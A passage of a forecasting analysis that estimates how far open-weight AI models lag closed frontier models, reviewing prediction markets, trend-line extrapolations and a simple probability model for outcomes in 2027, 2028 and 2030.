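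The forecasters may also have assessed the models correctly but misjudged how generous the judges would be. OpenAI's o1 was almost ten ECI points ahead of DeepSeek-V3 on the day, so the answer would have been No under a rule requiring first place. A forecaster who doesn't know the rule has to guess how generous the judge will be, and that guess can matter more than any fact about the models.

### The trend line that reached zero on 3 December

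*Prediction* (Dborin, 2026), a June 2026 post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, half-jokingly predicted that open models would catch up with closed ones on 3 December 2026. Dborin measured the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, fitted a straight line to its decline since summer 2024 and extended the line to zero. He then repeated the exercise on 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks and found that the average lag had been flat throughout, at just under five months.

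On 3 December Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. The trend line was therefore wrong by about three months, and the flat average by about two in the other direction. But Raschka used the Progress Index, and the trend line came closer on a later version of the index that Dborin had used. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on that version, two points more than Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Only Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released on 22 September, scored higher, at 58. On that version, K3.1 Pro was 43 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 72 days behind on 3 December.

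The exact date was never credible, because one model could move it by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives lags on the same index of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June. A line from V3 to V4 Pro, when extended, reaches zero in mid-September 2026, but a line from V3 to GLM-5.2 doesn't reach it until late March 2027. Both lines start from the longest lag in the series, which makes the decline look steeper than it would from a typical lag.

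Coding accounts for much of the fall in the lag. On the firm's coding index, open models went from 15 months behind to a month or two, while on most of the other benchmarks the lag grew moderately. Once the coding lag was close to zero, it could reduce the overall lag very little further, so the decline was bound to slow. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew the chart with the ECI and got a meaningfully different curve, without the sudden collapse at the end.

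A straight line also continues past zero, so extending it into 2027 would put open models further and further ahead of closed ones. But the lag can hold steady while both sides improve, and even a follower with equal compute would need time to train its model. In June, a curve that levels off at two or three months would have fit the data about as well and given a better forecast.

### What other forecasts ask

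*You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, November 2024) contains about 30 questions. Two of them concern the release lag in 2027 and in 2030, and Manifold users later turned these into markets. On 9 May 2026, the expected lag in the market for 2027 was 9.3 months, with a 50% chance of more than six months and a 26% chance of more than twelve.

That market had two traders. Its text also gives them a misleading starting point, because it describes a steady two-year delay, but its example, the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, was 16 months.

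The market for 2030 shows how little such prices can mean. In September 2025, with four traders, Manifold's estimate was 14 months, with a 19% chance of more than two years. By 19 April 2026, a fifth trader had joined and the total traded had risen by about 115 units of play money. The estimate was then 21.6 months, with a 62% chance of more than two years. Nothing that happened to open models in those seven months could justify such a change.

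Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* stood at 75% on the same day, with 16 traders and a horizon of 2030. The question comes from a claim on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One trader objected that the premise was false, since the gap hadn't exceeded eight months since mid-2023. That claim is too strong for the period before Llama 3.1 405B, but the lag has been under a year since then. Another trader replied that the year was only meant to show the direction, and that closed laboratories use their best models internally for months before release. So it's unclear whether the traders behind the 75% expect the lag to double or only expect closed models to stay ahead.

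Market probabilities are much higher when the target is a fixed model. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5*, which runs to the end of 2026, stood at 75% and 86% in two saved copies of its page from early that year. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on the ECI in April 2026.

In mid-2026, FutureSearch gave a 13% chance that an open-weight model would hold first place on at least a quarter of the days in 2027. It put the chance of one reaching first place at all at 35% to 45%, which implies about a one-in-three chance of then staying there long enough. The median lead lasts only about seven weeks, and the question requires 91 days. The 13% forecast also implies at least a 3% chance that an open model leads on a randomly chosen day in 2027, because a quarter of 13% is about 3%.

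*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives no probability. The blog post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* quotes his prediction of "far more divergence" between the proprietary frontier and open-source models. He acknowledged that open models were pretty good but expected this to change because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods.

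He is usually said to have been wrong, and he was if the gap is measured in time. At the end of June 2024, the best open-weight model was more than 15 months behind on the ECI. In the first five months of 2026, the average delay, measured the same way, was about seven months. But the score gap widened from 4.3 points to 8, so in a sense open and closed models did diverge. Closed models were improving faster than before, so even a shorter delay left open models further behind in points.

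Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed more specifically in the comments on that post that some minor laboratory might release the open equivalent of a February 2027 closed model in 2028, a lag of 11 to 22 months. He wasn't confident about this. His reason was that AI would by then be speeding up AI research, and the forecast depends almost entirely on whether that happens.

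| Forecast | Date | What it asks | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RyanBeck and colleagues | 27 December 2024 | Frontier open-source model on 1 January 2028 | 30% |
| Manifold, Carlini question | 9 May 2026 | Release lag in 2027 | 9.3 months |
| Manifold, Carlini question | 19 April 2026 | Release lag in 2030 | 21.6 months |
| Manifold, one year behind | 19 April 2026 | Open models still at least a year behind, to 2030 | 75% |
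| Manifold, Opus 4.5 | Early 2026 | An open model beats a fixed target by the end of 2026 | 75% and 86% |
| FutureSearch | Mid-2026 | First place on a quarter of the days in 2027 | 13% |

Of these, only the forecast on RyanBeck and colleagues' Metaculus page answers the yearly question, and it is two years old. A second Metaculus page shows 50% for 2028 if the EU regulates foundation models. It's hard to see why regulation would raise the chance from 30%, so the higher figure probably comes from a handful of people.

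### A simple model

The chance of a Yes is the chance that a developer who publishes weights has a good enough model, multiplied by the chance that the weights are out in time:

P(Yes) = P(G ≤ m) × q.

G is the score gap on the date, m is the allowed shortfall, and q is the chance that people can download the model by then, given that it exists.

Forecasters have predicted benchmark scores more accurately than the behaviour of companies and the public. Epoch AI reports that 421 people forecast benchmark results for 2025. Their median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. P(G ≤ m) is therefore probably the easier of the two factors to estimate reliably.

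The inputs below are illustrative.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score gap | 8 ECI points | Average for January to May 2026 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 3 points | Between 1 and 4.3, as explained below |
| Chance that the developer publishes at all | 90% | Judgement |
| Wait between first sale and download | 20 days | Between the waits for K3.1 Pro and the longest estimate for K3 |
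| Time between flagships | 182 days | Moonshot's recent pace |

A 20-day wait in a 182-day cycle includes 1 January 11% of the time, so q is 0.9 × 0.89, or 0.80.

The standard deviation is the hardest input to choose. Calculated from the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's table, the daily gap had a standard deviation of only about one point from 1 January to 28 May 2026. But that period covers five months and a handful of models. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, which went back to 2023, had a 90% interval from 0 to 14 points. If we treat that interval as the spread of the gap itself, the standard deviation is 4.3 points.

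A year ahead, the truth is probably between the two. People tend to choose ranges that are too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found this even among readers he asked for ranges they were 90% sure of. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them.

With a normal distribution, the model gives these results for a date about a year away:

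| Allowed shortfall (m) | P(G ≤ m), deviation 1 | Deviation 3 | Deviation 4.3 | P(Yes), deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (level or ahead) | Almost 0 | 0.4% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 4 points | Almost 0 | 9% | 18% | 7% |
| 6 points | 2% | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| 8 points | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 points | 98% | 75% | 68% | 60% |

The probability of a Yes depends only on the difference between m and the mean. If the true mean is 10 points, each threshold has the probability now shown for a threshold two points lower, so the chance of a Yes under an eight-point rule would fall from 40% to 20%.

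The record for early 2026 is even more sensitive to the threshold. The gap was 8 points or less on 101 of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May, or 68%. It was 7 points or less on 12 of them, or 8%. A question writer who picked 7 points because it was Epoch AI's older average would have got almost the opposite result from one who picked 8.

The bell curve is unreliable in its lower tail, so the 0.3% chance of drawing level is probably too low. Open models do sometimes get close, as Llama 3.1 405B did in July 2024, and a lucky result or a quiet month for closed developers could close the remaining gap. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese laboratory will overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. But Epoch AI found that American developers had made every ECI leader since 2023 and that Chinese models had always been at least four months behind.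 For a date in early 2028, 2% seems reasonable, using FutureSearch's implied 3% of days as a guide.

This calculation counts some delays twice. Epoch's average gap already includes some waiting, because Epoch compares models that people could already download, and multiplying by q counts part of that waiting again. The error is probably small, since the known long waits began with Kimi K3 in July, and it is partly offset because an older model may still qualify if the newest one is late.

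### The effect of release timing

All else equal, the chance of a Yes under the eight-point rule is 45% if the developer publishes on launch day, 42% if it waits 12 days and 31% if it waits 58 days.

A model is much easier to forecast when its developer has promised a release date. Moonshot opened paid access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (some reports give the 24th). The day after the launch, Franzen (2026) wrote in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it would almost certainly become the best open-weight model on 4 November. Moonshot published the weights that day, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports, so the wait was twelve days. A developer with a record of keeping such promises deserves a probability well over 90% for the next one, provided the promised date is before 1 January.

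Closed releases matter just as much under a points rule. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro widened the gap to 9.5 points. On 20 April Kimi K2.6 narrowed it to 6.1, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to 7.8. If closed developers keep releasing flagships in November and December, as they did in 2025 and 2026, the gap on 1 January will tend to be wider than its yearly average, and a forecast based on that average will be too optimistic about open models.

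### Estimates for 2027, 2028 and 2030

The estimates below depend on the rule and assume that a judge can get the scores the rule requires. The first row means a clear lead, not a tie.

| Rule | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright first place | Under 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Gap of at most 8 ECI points | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Lag of at most six months | 85% | 45% | 35% |

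For 2027, the six-month rule looks safest, because K3.1 Pro already passes it on the Progress Index. The remaining 15% is the risk that it fails on the ECI, which the wording suggested for a new question uses first. To pass, K3.1 Pro must beat Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. It may not, since open models do worse on some kinds of test, including cybersecurity, and Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. If the ECI has no score for K3.1 Pro by the end of March and the judge uses the Progress Index instead, the answer should be Yes.

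A judge who required an unrestricted licence would have to exclude K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre, companies that sell the model as a service and take in more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display its name.

The 50% for the eight-point rule is not much better than a guess. The gap was five points on 1 September, but Fable 5.2 has since raised the closed frontier by a lot, and this forecast was made without the new ECI scores.

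For 2028, the eight-point figure comes directly from the model. For the six-month rule, we estimate a 55% chance that the lag is short enough. On central ECI estimates, the best open-weight model passed the six-month test on only 40 of the 148 days in early 2026, or 27%, but the autumn's results on the Progress Index were much better. The 55% allows for both results and for the new limits on Chinese developers' chips. If the Chinese government lets releases continue, the wait between sale and download lowers the chance to 49%. If it stops them, the chance seems to be about 10%, because Amazon's Ergo was already 175 days behind on its first day. With an illustrative 10% chance that the government stops releases, the overall probability is 45%.

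For 2030, the inputs are a mean gap of 9 points, a standard deviation of 5 and a q of 0.7. These give 29% for the eight-point rule and about 3% for first place. For the six-month rule, a 50% chance of a short enough lag, multiplied by q, gives 35%. The mean is higher because closed laboratories may use AI to speed up their research, and q is lower because more developers may withhold their best models. Both values are little more than guesses. A forecaster who expects research to speed up as sharply as Kokotajlo does should give much lower probabilities.

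### Why one year's answer affects the next

The same few developers, chip rules and governments will affect the answer in both 2028 and 2029. A Yes in 2028 would be evidence that these conditions still favour open models, so it should raise the estimate for 2029.

Suppose we think two situations are equally likely. In one, open developers keep up, and the six-month rule gives a Yes 80% of the time. In the other, they have lost access to chips or stopped publishing, and the rule gives a Yes 10% of the time. The chance of a Yes in each year is then 45%. If the same situation holds in 2028 and 2029, a Yes in 2028 raises the chance for 2029 to 72%, and a No lowers it to 23%. The chance of a Yes in both years is 33%, whereas multiplying 45% by 45% would give 20%.

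These figures are illustrative too, and the link between years weakens as the dates get further apart. By 2030, for example, Chinese chips may be much better, or an American company may lead in open models. Judging can also link the results, because if the same people apply the same unclear text every year, a generous reading in one year makes a generous reading in the next more likely.

### What should change these estimates

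The table shows how far some observations should move the estimates for the six-month rule. The sizes are judgements.

| Observation | Date affected | Estimate now | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ECI puts K3.1 Pro above Fable 5 | 2027 | 85% | 98% |
| The ECI puts K3.1 Pro below Fable 5, and no other open model is above it | 2027 | 85% | Under 5% |
| Moonshot publishes Kimi K4 by July 2027, less than three months behind | 2028 | 45% | 60% |
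| Kimi K4 slips past October 2027 and nobody else fills the gap | 2028 | 45% | 25% |
| China ends automatic licences for open releases | 2028 | 45% | 20% |
| An American developer takes the open lead and keeps publishing | 2030 | 35% | 50% |
| A Chinese developer trains a leading model on domestic chips | 2030 | 35% | 45% |

Some news should barely move the six-month estimates. A new closed flagship in December 2027 would come too late to count for 1 January 2028. A press report that an open model has "matched the frontier" should also have little effect until someone other than the developer has tested the downloadable version.

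For 2028, the most informative evidence will be the first two flagships that Chinese developers train mainly after October 2026, when Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. If both come out within about three months of the closed models they match, the defences and the chip rule have probably done less than people expected. If both come out six months or more after those models, that would be enough to lower the 2028 estimate to about 25%.
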